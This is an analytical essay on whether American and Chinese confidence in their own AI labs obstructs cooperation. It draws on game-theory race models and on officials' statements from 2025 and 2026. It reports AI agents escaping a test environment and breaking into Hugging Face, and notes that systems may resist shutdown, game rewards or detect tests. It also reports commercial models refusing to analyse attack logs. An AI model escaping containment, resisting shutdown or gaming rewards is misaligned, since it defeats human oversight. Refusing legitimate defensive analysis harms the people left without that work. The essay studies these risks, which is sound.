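# National confidence in controlling AI alone, and how it obstructs cooperation between rival powers

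## What is the objection, and what must a state believe for it to hold?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each treats the technology as part of its rivalry with the other. After their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. What it can achieve depends on whether they share any interests. Many researchers think they share at least one, since neither would gain from an AI system that no human can control. One objection is that this interest does not motivate governments, because each expects its own scientists to keep their systems under control and worries about the other side's systems.

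Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this is hard. Developers train a model partly by rewarding the behaviour they like, but the reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so that behaviour does not show which goal a model has. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

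Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. They might not be able to switch it off, since a capable enough system would have reason to prevent that whatever its goals. Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is.

### The argument from shared interest

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers in both countries are building systems that they may one day fail to control, and they do not know how to rule this out.
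2. The damage from such a failure would cross borders.
3. So a loss of control in either country would harm both.
4. Precautions cost time, and a country that takes them alone may fall behind.
5. Both countries therefore do better by taking precautions together than by racing without them.

Testimony from people who follow the field in both countries supports the first step. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that even the leading AI scientists, in Silicon Valley or Shanghai, do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. The step about borders does not hold for every AI failure. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an article for the state-owned China Daily, points out that a self-driving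 car that malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco does local damage, which each country can handle with its own rules. He sees a case for cooperation only on failures that spread across borders.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for early work on neural networks, said in an interview with Yicai Global (2025), *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, that all countries want to prevent AI from taking over, so a country that found a good way to do so would happily share it. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) observed that deterrence has kept nuclear weapons from being an overwhelming threat to those who lack them, whereas merely developing a sufficiently advanced AI puts every state at risk of an accident. In that respect, states have more to gain from an agreement on AI than they ever had from one on nuclear weapons.

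In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model the argument as a game in which two states each decide whether to race towards AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every intellectual task. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. With these payoffs, restraint requires little trust, since a state should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine.

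### The objection

That result depends on the lone racer's reward being only 2. Katzke and Futerman set it so low because they think that even the winner would face grave risks of war, of losing control and of wrecking its own political system. A government that trusts its own laboratories would set it higher. Suppose, leaving war and politics aside, that sole possession of a controlled system is worth 20 and a loss of control is worth 0. A state that gives itself a one-in-ten chance of keeping control then values racing alone at 2. A state with the same technology but more confidence in its engineers might put that chance at nine in ten, and so value racing alone at 18. That is more than the 10 it would get from joint restraint, so it would prefer to race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

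*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, makes the general point that cooperation depends on how each state perceives the benefits and harms of AI. The same two countries can be in different games depending on those perceptions. In the game called Deadlock, each side would rather both race than both hold back, so diplomats have no common interest to work with.

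The objection is that a state which trusts its own developers does not think their systems put it at risk. It may accept everything researchers say about loss of control and still think the warning applies to others. It cares about safety because it fears its rival's systems, so it wants the rival to take precautions but sees little reason to take more itself. If both governments reason this way, each will demand precautions from the other and offer none in return.

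Katzke and Futerman give an example in which such a state knows the risk and goes ahead anyway. The United States is about to build a system of this kind and is 90 per cent sure it can control it, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, ending in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. It builds because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. If it were only 75 per cent sure of control, building would carry a 25 per cent risk, and it would hold back.

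Parts of the objection are older than the present rivalry. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, describes a dispute between writers who wanted regulation to slow AI down for safety and writers who answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. That answer assumes rivalry, but not that any state is confident it can control AI alone. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong came closer to the objection when they predicted that an arms race would tend to put in front whichever states had "the most optimistic estimates" of the danger or cared least about it. On this view, even if most governments judged the danger soberly, it would not help much, because the most optimistic one could still take the lead.

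The part of the objection about self-image comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay first posted in 2023 under another title, he writes that "each racer is banking on being the best holder of that power". He says nations see themselves as necessary guardians against hostile powers and expect to keep control of what they build. Aguirre thinks they are wrong because no human institution could reliably control AI of that kind. A reader can reject this much stronger claim and still recognize the attitude and consider it an obstacle to cooperation.

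### What "we can handle it" contains

National confidence is a state's belief that its own developers and regulators will keep its AI systems under control. Officials tend to mix this belief with a comparison to other states and a degree of certainty, but each of the three can be right or wrong separately. The distinction comes from the study of individuals. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy complained that researchers had used "overconfidence" for different errors, and they gave each error its own name.

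Overestimation means rating one's own ability or chance of success higher than it is. A student who got three of ten quiz questions right but thinks he got five has overestimated his score. An official who says, "Our laboratories will keep their systems under control," is overestimating if the laboratories' real chance of doing so is lower than the official supposes, regardless of what is happening abroad.

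Overplacement is the mistake of ranking oneself too highly, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. An official might make this mistake by saying, "Our companies test their models properly, and theirs cut corners." Checking that claim requires facts about both countries. Suppose American developers run a 20 per cent risk of losing control of some future system and Chinese developers a 30 per cent risk (the numbers are invented). An American official who calls the Chinese laboratories more dangerous is right, but she is badly wrong if she also puts the American risk at 1 per cent. Underestimating her own country's risk does more to sustain the objection than overplacement does, because a government that thought its own developers merely less dangerous than the rival's would still have a reason to want precautions at home.

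Overprecision means being surer of an estimate than the evidence allows. In Moore and Healy's illustration, 100 students are each at least 90 per cent sure they scored below five, but 20 of them scored above it. An official's equivalent would be to say, "We understand this technology and need nobody to check our work." A government that is sure its laboratories will cope has no reason to pay for tests or to listen when a foreign researcher finds a fault, whereas one that thinks they will probably cope still does. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning advanced systems would make governments and companies complacent. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either way about whether AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes threatens human survival.

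Making one of these errors does not imply making another. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people tend to overrate their own score but believe they did worse than others. Confidence is also not an error in itself, since a state might have good grounds for it.

The belief that the rival is careless can also come from ignorance. Sheehan argues that leaders who have no information about the other side's testing and guardrails will "understandably assume the worst", namely that the rival has given up on safety to build the most powerful system first. He expects this of both governments, and he proposes limited exchanges on safety partly to correct it. A government knows at least something about its own laboratories, so this lack of information affects only its judgment of the rival.

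Ignorance alone would not produce that result, though. In Moore and Healy's theory, people also know less about others than about themselves, but they fill the gap with their prior expectations. In the simplest version, they expect others to do about as well as they do. The leaders Sheehan describes expect worse of the other party because it is a rival. His account is plausible, but it is his judgement from long observation, and he cites no interviews or documents in which an official reasons this way.

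More information will not always help, either. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and may skimp on safety to win. In that model, information about how capable the teams are makes disaster more likely. Sheehan, however, wants governments to learn about each other's safeguards, and a government could learn a good deal about how a rival tests its models without learning how close the rival is to winning.

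### Denial, ambition and distrust

Several other attitudes lead a government to act the same way and are easy to mistake for confidence. One is denial, the view that the danger is unreal or too distant to matter. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss AI beyond human control as science fiction, because they have no concrete experience of it. A government in denial takes no precautions against losing control, and neither does a confident one, but only the confident one fears that its rival's systems will escape.

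It can be hard to tell from public statements whether a government trusts its country's alignment work or does not worry about alignment at all. DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), published by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes Xi's July 2026 speech as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. It also says it is not clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers use the term. If they do not, their calm about Chinese models would be poor evidence that they trust Chinese alignment work. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), one contributor reports that many Chinese and American experts share similar concerns and think some risks are too large for any country to handle alone, but these experts' views do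 not establish what their governments fear.

A government may also race out of ambition, rating the danger accurately but thinking that losing would be worse. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Such officials would not be overconfident, but most of humanity might reject how they rank the outcomes.

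The American example from Katzke and Futerman combines this ranking with confidence in controlling AI. The imagined United States considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as a threat to human survival. If it instead thought the threat to survival was three times as bad as Chinese dominance, and expected China to keep control of whatever it built, it would hold back even though it was still 90 per cent sure that its own engineers could keep control.

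Distrust can also block cooperation. A state may accept that it could lose control of its own systems and want both sides to slow down, but still refuse to do so because it expects the other to cheat. In Katzke and Futerman's game, this is enough to start a race when a state puts the chance of its rival's restraint below one in nine. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that the issue is whether China and the United States trust each other to act with restraint, not whether they understand the risks. If she is right, the objection from national confidence misidentifies the main obstacle to cooperation.

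Distrust of a rival can look like a belief that the rival is careless. In *Beyond the AI Race*, another 2026 essay, Xiao warns that where trust is low, a malfunctioning system may look like a deliberate attack. A government that fears Chinese or American AI for this reason fears hostility, and it may still think the rival's engineers are competent. Sheehan similarly says that talks between the two countries can build each side's confidence that the other understands the risks, even without trust in its intentions. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) formally models two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology, and it also treats their technical knowledge and the enmity between them as separate influences on their willingness to cut corners.

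These distinctions matter because evidence that changes one attitude may leave the others unchanged. Suppose an American laboratory loses control of a model for a day, and the White House learns of it. A government that was confident in its developers should trust them less, and one that had thought the danger imaginary should doubt that view. A government that had already accepted a high risk would have much less new reason to stop. The incident would not show that China would keep a promise. Officials might still think American developers are safer than Chinese ones, if they conclude that a failure in a careful American laboratory makes a worse one in China more likely.

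Inspections that reliably proved Chinese developers had paused would reassure an American official who feared cheating. But an official who believed that American laboratories had solved the problem of controlling AI would welcome the news and see no reason to pause as well.

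## Do American officials see the danger mainly in China?

Senior American officials often describe China as the main danger in AI. In their speeches and interviews of 2025 and 2026, they mostly worry that China will pull ahead, copy American models, or use AI to censor, spy and break into computer networks. They rarely worry that a Chinese system will escape its makers. They also seldom claim that American laboratories can control what they build, and the Trump administration concedes in its AI plan that experts understand these systems poorly. The fullest American case that China is the careless party came from outside government, in 2023.

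### The case that China is careless

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the technology, warned that "China possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" within a decade. The commission was worried about losing the lead, which could happen even if China ran its laboratories well.

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quoted it in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), an article for the magazine Foreign Affairs. Their own argument was that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China". By accidents they meant harm that engineers cause unintentionally, such as trading programs that crash a market or a cyberattack that spreads far beyond its target. They set aside the more extreme fears about superhuman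 AI, so loss of control is only a minor part of their argument.

Drexel and Kelley argue first that the Chinese authorities suppress news of disasters, so the public forgets them and cannot press for reform, and business owners who are seldom held to account neglect safety. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the government found scapegoats, promised reforms and buried the wreckage. In Ohio, by contrast, legislators were working on new safety rules within months of a toxic train derailment in February 2023. Drexel and Kelley think censorship also explains why Chinese people are so optimistic about technology. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans.

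They think China's ambition adds to the danger. China wants to be the world's leading centre for AI by 2030, and they expect a challenger to accept more risk than the country in the lead. They also expect China to handle an accident badly, because local officials hide bad news from their superiors to protect their careers. By their account, the government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. Seven million people had already left Wuhan by the time the government acknowledged, in January 2020, that the new coronavirus spread between humans.

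Drexel and Kelley answer two objections. The first is that China has been comparatively willing to regulate AI, to which they reply that much of its AI law serves to keep companies obedient and suppress information that threatens the regime. The second is that Chinese models lag behind American ones and so carry less risk, to which they reply that Chinese developers can copy or steal American models and remove the safety features. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, from the same year, Kelley wondered whether China's support for international standards was "all for show", and Drexel wanted the United States to monitor Chinese laboratories and restrict their supply of chips.

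The point about concealment is the strongest, since other countries cannot prepare for an accident that nobody reports. It is also a reason to seek an agreement with China on reporting accidents. The rest of the evidence is weaker because it comes from railways, food and epidemics rather than AI laboratories. Drexel and Kelley acknowledged that China's pursuit of AI had not yet caused a crisis. The survey measured public opinion of AI, which is little evidence of how engineers test it. Kelley said in the interview that optimism alone does not necessarily make China more dangerous.

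They also wrote that the United States, as the leader in AI, faced a high risk of damaging failures, and they urged its companies and government to do more about safety. The objection from national confidence applies to an official who accepts only their claims about China.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race with China is helping to justify abandoning risk thresholds that engineers developed for nuclear systems, and it cites Drexel and Kelley's article as an example. That criticism is harsh, given what Drexel and Kelley asked of American companies, although others may have used their ranking for that purpose.

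Drexel and Kelley's picture of China as a country that sees almost no downside in AI is no longer accurate, if it ever was. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that people in Chinese AI had significantly changed how they viewed and discussed safety over the previous two years, and China has since set up an AI safety institute, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied. Neither development proves that Chinese companies test their models well. In April 2022, a year before Drexel and Kelley's article, their own think tank published a commentary that took a more balanced view (CNAS, 2022). It called AI "profoundly fragile" and urged both countries to reduce the danger of accidents.

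Their description of the United States has aged worse. In 2023 they wrote that its government and Silicon Valley were years into a backlash against the "move fast and break things" mentality. But in February 2025 the vice president told a summit in Paris that the usual response to AI was "too risk averse".

### What the Trump administration fears from China

JD Vance gave that speech on 11 February, and little of it concerned control (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, notes that Vance did concede this did not mean all safety concerns "go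 out the window".

Without naming China, Vance accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, and he warned other countries that partnering with such regimes would give them access to those countries' information infrastructure. All of these are deliberate acts by governments whose AI systems work as intended. The failures he mentioned at home were image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, which he blamed on their makers' politics. When large companies asked for safety regulation, he suspected them of protecting their market position.

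In July 2025 the White House published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. It opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also provides for government tests of Chinese models, which should look for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Alignment here means agreement with the party line, so a Chinese model could fail the test because its developers had controlled it very well.

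Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who calls himself one of the point people on the administration's AI policy, has said the most about China. On 23 June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he put this above concerns about safety or jobs. At an event on 8 September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that on the same day three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, by extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process.

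On 20 November, just back from Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent gave an interview to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he praised the two presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But he called them dangerous because people were using them in cyberattacks, so this was a complaint about misuse too.

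Members of Congress have drafted bills out of similar concerns. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced in February 2025, would keep the Chinese company's chatbot off federal devices because its sponsors fear that users' data would reach Beijing. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would stop most federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Both bills address who controls a model and its data, and they would make sense even if no AI system ever escaped its operators' control.

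Bessent comes closest to expressing national confidence when he explains why the two governments can talk. On 14 May he said the discussions were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". He evidently thinks American practice is good enough to be the standard for everyone else, though he did not say it was good enough to keep advanced AI under control.

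He also seems to treat the American lead as a form of safety. A lead might protect the United States against Chinese cyberattacks or military pressure, but it would not help if an American system stopped obeying its operators. It could also expose the country to that danger first, since the leading country runs the most capable systems before anyone else.

### What officials admit about American AI

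In its AI Action Plan, the administration acknowledges part of this problem. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) quotes the plan's admission that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood". The passage, which makes no exception for American systems, appears under a proposal to invest in ways to interpret and control AI. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomes the plan's warning that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks to national security, including from cyberattacks. The administration is therefore not claiming that American developers have solved the problem.

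Elsewhere in the plan, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the White House argues that because America leads, the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. That is a good reason to study American models, but it treats their risks mainly as advance notice of what China will have. Americans would face the same risks even while only American companies were running such systems.

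Trump has been more dismissive. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Reporters asked Trump about this the next day in Ireland. *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he acknowledged some regulation was needed but gave no details. He attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". When asked later whether he was minimising the risks, he replied, "I'm not downplaying," and predicted that AI would do far more good than bad.

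These remarks mix several attitudes. His claim that the feared events will not happen is denial, and his repeated point about winning is ambition. He came closer to national confidence when he called the United States "the most sophisticated country in the world", a remark also carried in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Axios reported that by 14 September he had added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which expresses confidence in a leader regardless of what American engineers can do.

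After he met Xi at the White House later that month, Trump gave a different reason for his reluctance to add guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. If he had thought American AI was already safe, he would not have needed that reason, because he could have said the guardrails were unnecessary.

David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, gave the companies a different answer. He wrote that they were setting the pace, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". He assumed that each company could stop if it chose to, and he did not address their argument that none of them wanted to slow down alone. *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, adds that he thought companies could be legally liable if their products caused a serious cyberattack. He was holding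 American companies responsible for the danger, which does not suggest that he trusted them.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, came closer to admitting that control could fail at home. The Associated Press quotes him as wanting "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". He added that losing America's edge over China would itself threaten national security, and that nobody needed to panic yet. He did not say which danger he would accept if avoiding one made the other worse.

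Bessent has also described a danger that does not depend on who is ahead. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He could still believe, as he said in June, that the biggest risk is China getting ahead, and regard loss of control as a smaller risk that both countries share. But unless he wanted only to teach the Chinese, he would have had little reason to propose an exchange if he were certain that American developers had nothing to learn.

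### Officials who look at home

Some Democrats blame American companies and the administration that oversees them. Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, wrote in September 2026 that technology executives were worried about the safety of their own products because the Trump administration had let the industry run unchecked. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House, called for decisive action to slow AI development. Both men were speaking less than two months before congressional elections, and Lieu ended his post by reminding readers that November was coming. They had a partisan reason to emphasize the danger at home, and the administration had a similar reason to emphasize danger from abroad. Some Republicans had also grown uneasy about Trump's apparent lack of worry, according to the Greek report.

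Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, argues for talks with China in his January 2026 essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Most of the dangers he lists involve terrorists, military escalation or financial crashes, but he also imagines a powerful misaligned system that threatens humanity. He does not say that this system would be Chinese, and he wants the two governments to deal with the danger directly.

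In office, Sullivan worked to keep America ahead so that AI would "work for us rather than against us", and he thinks diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. His career is evidence that an official can want the lead and still accept that both countries face a common danger.

Sullivan also knows first-hand why agreement is slow. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan blames Chinese scepticism about American proposals and Beijing's reluctance to differ openly from Russia, which had opposed similar language. He does not mention American overconfidence, but an American negotiator would be less likely to notice it on his own side.

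Kulacki (2025) thinks the story of an AI race has made cooperation with China unacceptable to many people in the American government and AI industry. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, he also writes that China's leaders seem more concerned about governing AI than American politicians are. His view of China rests largely on what one Chinese university expert told a meeting in Tokyo. His point about the race story fits what Vance, Trump and Bessent have said in public, but within a year of his article they had agreed to a dialogue with China.

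### Public words and private beliefs

These speakers all had political reasons for saying what they did, so their statements may not show what they believed. Bessent issued his September warning at an event held by Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, when Americans were protesting against data centres near their homes. The Straits Times interpreted the warning as aimed at the protesters. His claim that China agreed to talks because America leads may have been sincere, but it would also have helped him defend the talks to Republicans who distrust China. Vance was trying to persuade European governments to regulate American companies less, and a frank account of what might go wrong in an American laboratory would have weakened his case.

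Friendly statements are open to the same doubt. When Bessent spoke in November of keeping human judgment in command, he was about to travel to a summit and had a diplomatic reason to emphasise whatever the two countries could agree on.

It is even harder to know what officials believe about things they do not mention. Vance did not say in Paris that American developers could keep advanced AI under control. He may have doubted it, never considered it, or taken it for granted.

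## Do Chinese officials see the danger mainly in the United States?

Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more openly than American officials do, and they usually treat it as a danger of the technology, whoever builds it. When they single out the United States, they mostly accuse it of trying to hold China back or of developing AI that could attack Chinese networks. The claim that American AI is out of control while Chinese AI is safe comes mainly from state media and social media. Few Chinese sources say outright that China's developers can control whatever they build, though several give reasons for not worrying much.

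These sources do not carry equal weight. Xi Jinping and the ministries state policy. The state-run newspapers Global Times and China Daily write editorials to persuade, in China Daily's case mainly foreigners. Company leaders say little in public about where AI is taking society, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. It adds that the Chinese state suppresses dissent, so their silence may not mean they are confident. Chinese scientists have more influence than their American peers because, as Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives dominate the American debate.

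### The reaction to the slowdown proposal

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers said that safety might require slowing AI down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, 2026) reports that some Chinese media covered these statements but the government did not respond. The government did respond to the essay Dario Amodei published on 12 September, which called for both a slowdown and tighter limits on chip exports to China.

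The next day the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. On 14 September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interests. China Daily described the calls by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play". In a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper said the calls were meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited about American AI.

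Two days later the Global Times extended the charge to Americans who opposed a slowdown. Chinese experts argue in its *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that both camps want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

These accusations concern American motives, not whether Chinese developers can keep advanced AI under control. One critic, Liu Shaoshan, came closer to doubting the danger itself. Liu, who works on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, says in the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is. In the same article, Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua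 scholar who sees distrust as the main obstacle to restraint, says Amodei wants to protect his company's competitive advantage. She has written at length about the risks of AI, so her suspicion of Amodei does not mean she dismisses his warning.

Even the harshest editorials accepted that control could fail. The Straits Times reported that the Global Times argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". China Daily wrote that the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", a line that also appears in The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. This line is close to the argument from shared interest, and it comes from the same editorial that made the accusation of a coordinated play.

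Guo was milder on 15 September. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said, "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own." Taken literally, his words mean that China cannot control AI alone either. But China also wants the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI, and *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that it wants an equal seat where countries set the standards. Guo's statement serves both aims, so he might have made it even if he believed Chinese laboratories could control AI on their own.

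Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China. They think the Communist Party will always respond to an attack on itself before considering any proposal that accompanies the attack. They found that Chinese technologists and policy experts were sceptical of Amodei's motives and doubted that a slowdown could work, but did not reject the idea outright. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. People who speak privately to American researchers may emphasise common ground, but they have less need to defend the party than newspaper writers do.

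### How Chinese media told the Hugging Face story

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that state-led channels on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence.

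The Chinese model was GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the model had "saved the day". *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes an expert who blamed the American preference for closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. He said their strict filters had shut out the defenders. The article also quotes experts who want China and the United States to cooperate on monitoring risks.

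GLM-5.2 did help, though less dramatically than these accounts suggest. Leading commercial models refused to examine Hugging Face's records of the attack because the material looked like an attempt at hacking, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had used the model to analyse the attack and had contained it very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the technical reports on the incident and found no evidence that open models had helped significantly with defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate afterwards.

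Even if GLM-5.2 had stopped the attack, that would not show that Chinese developers control their systems better. Hugging Face chose the model because it would analyse dangerous material that other models refused, and because the company could run it privately. Neither reason is evidence of how GLM-5.2 would behave as an agent given a difficult goal in a badly secured test environment.

The Ministry of Science and Technology's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, was more sober. On 29 August it published a detailed account based on the investigators' reports, and the passages that ChinaTalk translates do not boast about Chinese models. It asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time and stop groups of agents from making each other more dangerous. In a separate article, the paper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, who advised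 treating every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the security company Qihoo 360, wanted strict limits on agents' running time, computing power and network access, with automatic shut-offs. Neither man suggested that Chinese agents needed less monitoring.

Chinese regulators also drew a general lesson. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. In the New York Times essay *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) writes that a senior official at the agency cited the American incidents when warning of "extreme loss of control". Officials may cite American examples simply because they are the best documented, and the agency had already written rules for AI agents in China.

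The hashtags are the clearest Chinese example of the belief that the other side is careless, but Beijing may not have ordered them. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese media know nationalism sells and often give stories a patriotic slant without being told to. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing understands that such threats will reach China but does not yet feel much urgency.

### Fear of American AI that works

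The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, instead warned in an article on 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber might put China's critical infrastructure in serious danger. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a news report from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, cites the article among several official statements. Chan thinks the minister meant attacks by adversaries, and adds that China is very worried the United States could use AI to strengthen cyber and military weapons aimed at it. An American security company had recently alarmed the Chinese by using AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, a messaging platform with 1.4 billion monthly users.

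Chen's warning, like Bessent's complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks, is about misuse and does not imply that the other country's engineers are incompetent.

### Reasons for calm

Faith in regulation is the closest thing to a Chinese statement of national confidence. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Most new models for the public must be registered with the government and pass a series of tests before release. The state has also shown that it can make developers wait. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules.

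How much confidence this testing justifies depends on what the government tests for. Chan says China's AI rules mostly address political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and chatbots that make users dependent on them. A model could pass those tests and still deceive its operators. Testing before release also comes too late if a system escapes while its developer is still evaluating it, as OpenAI's agents did.

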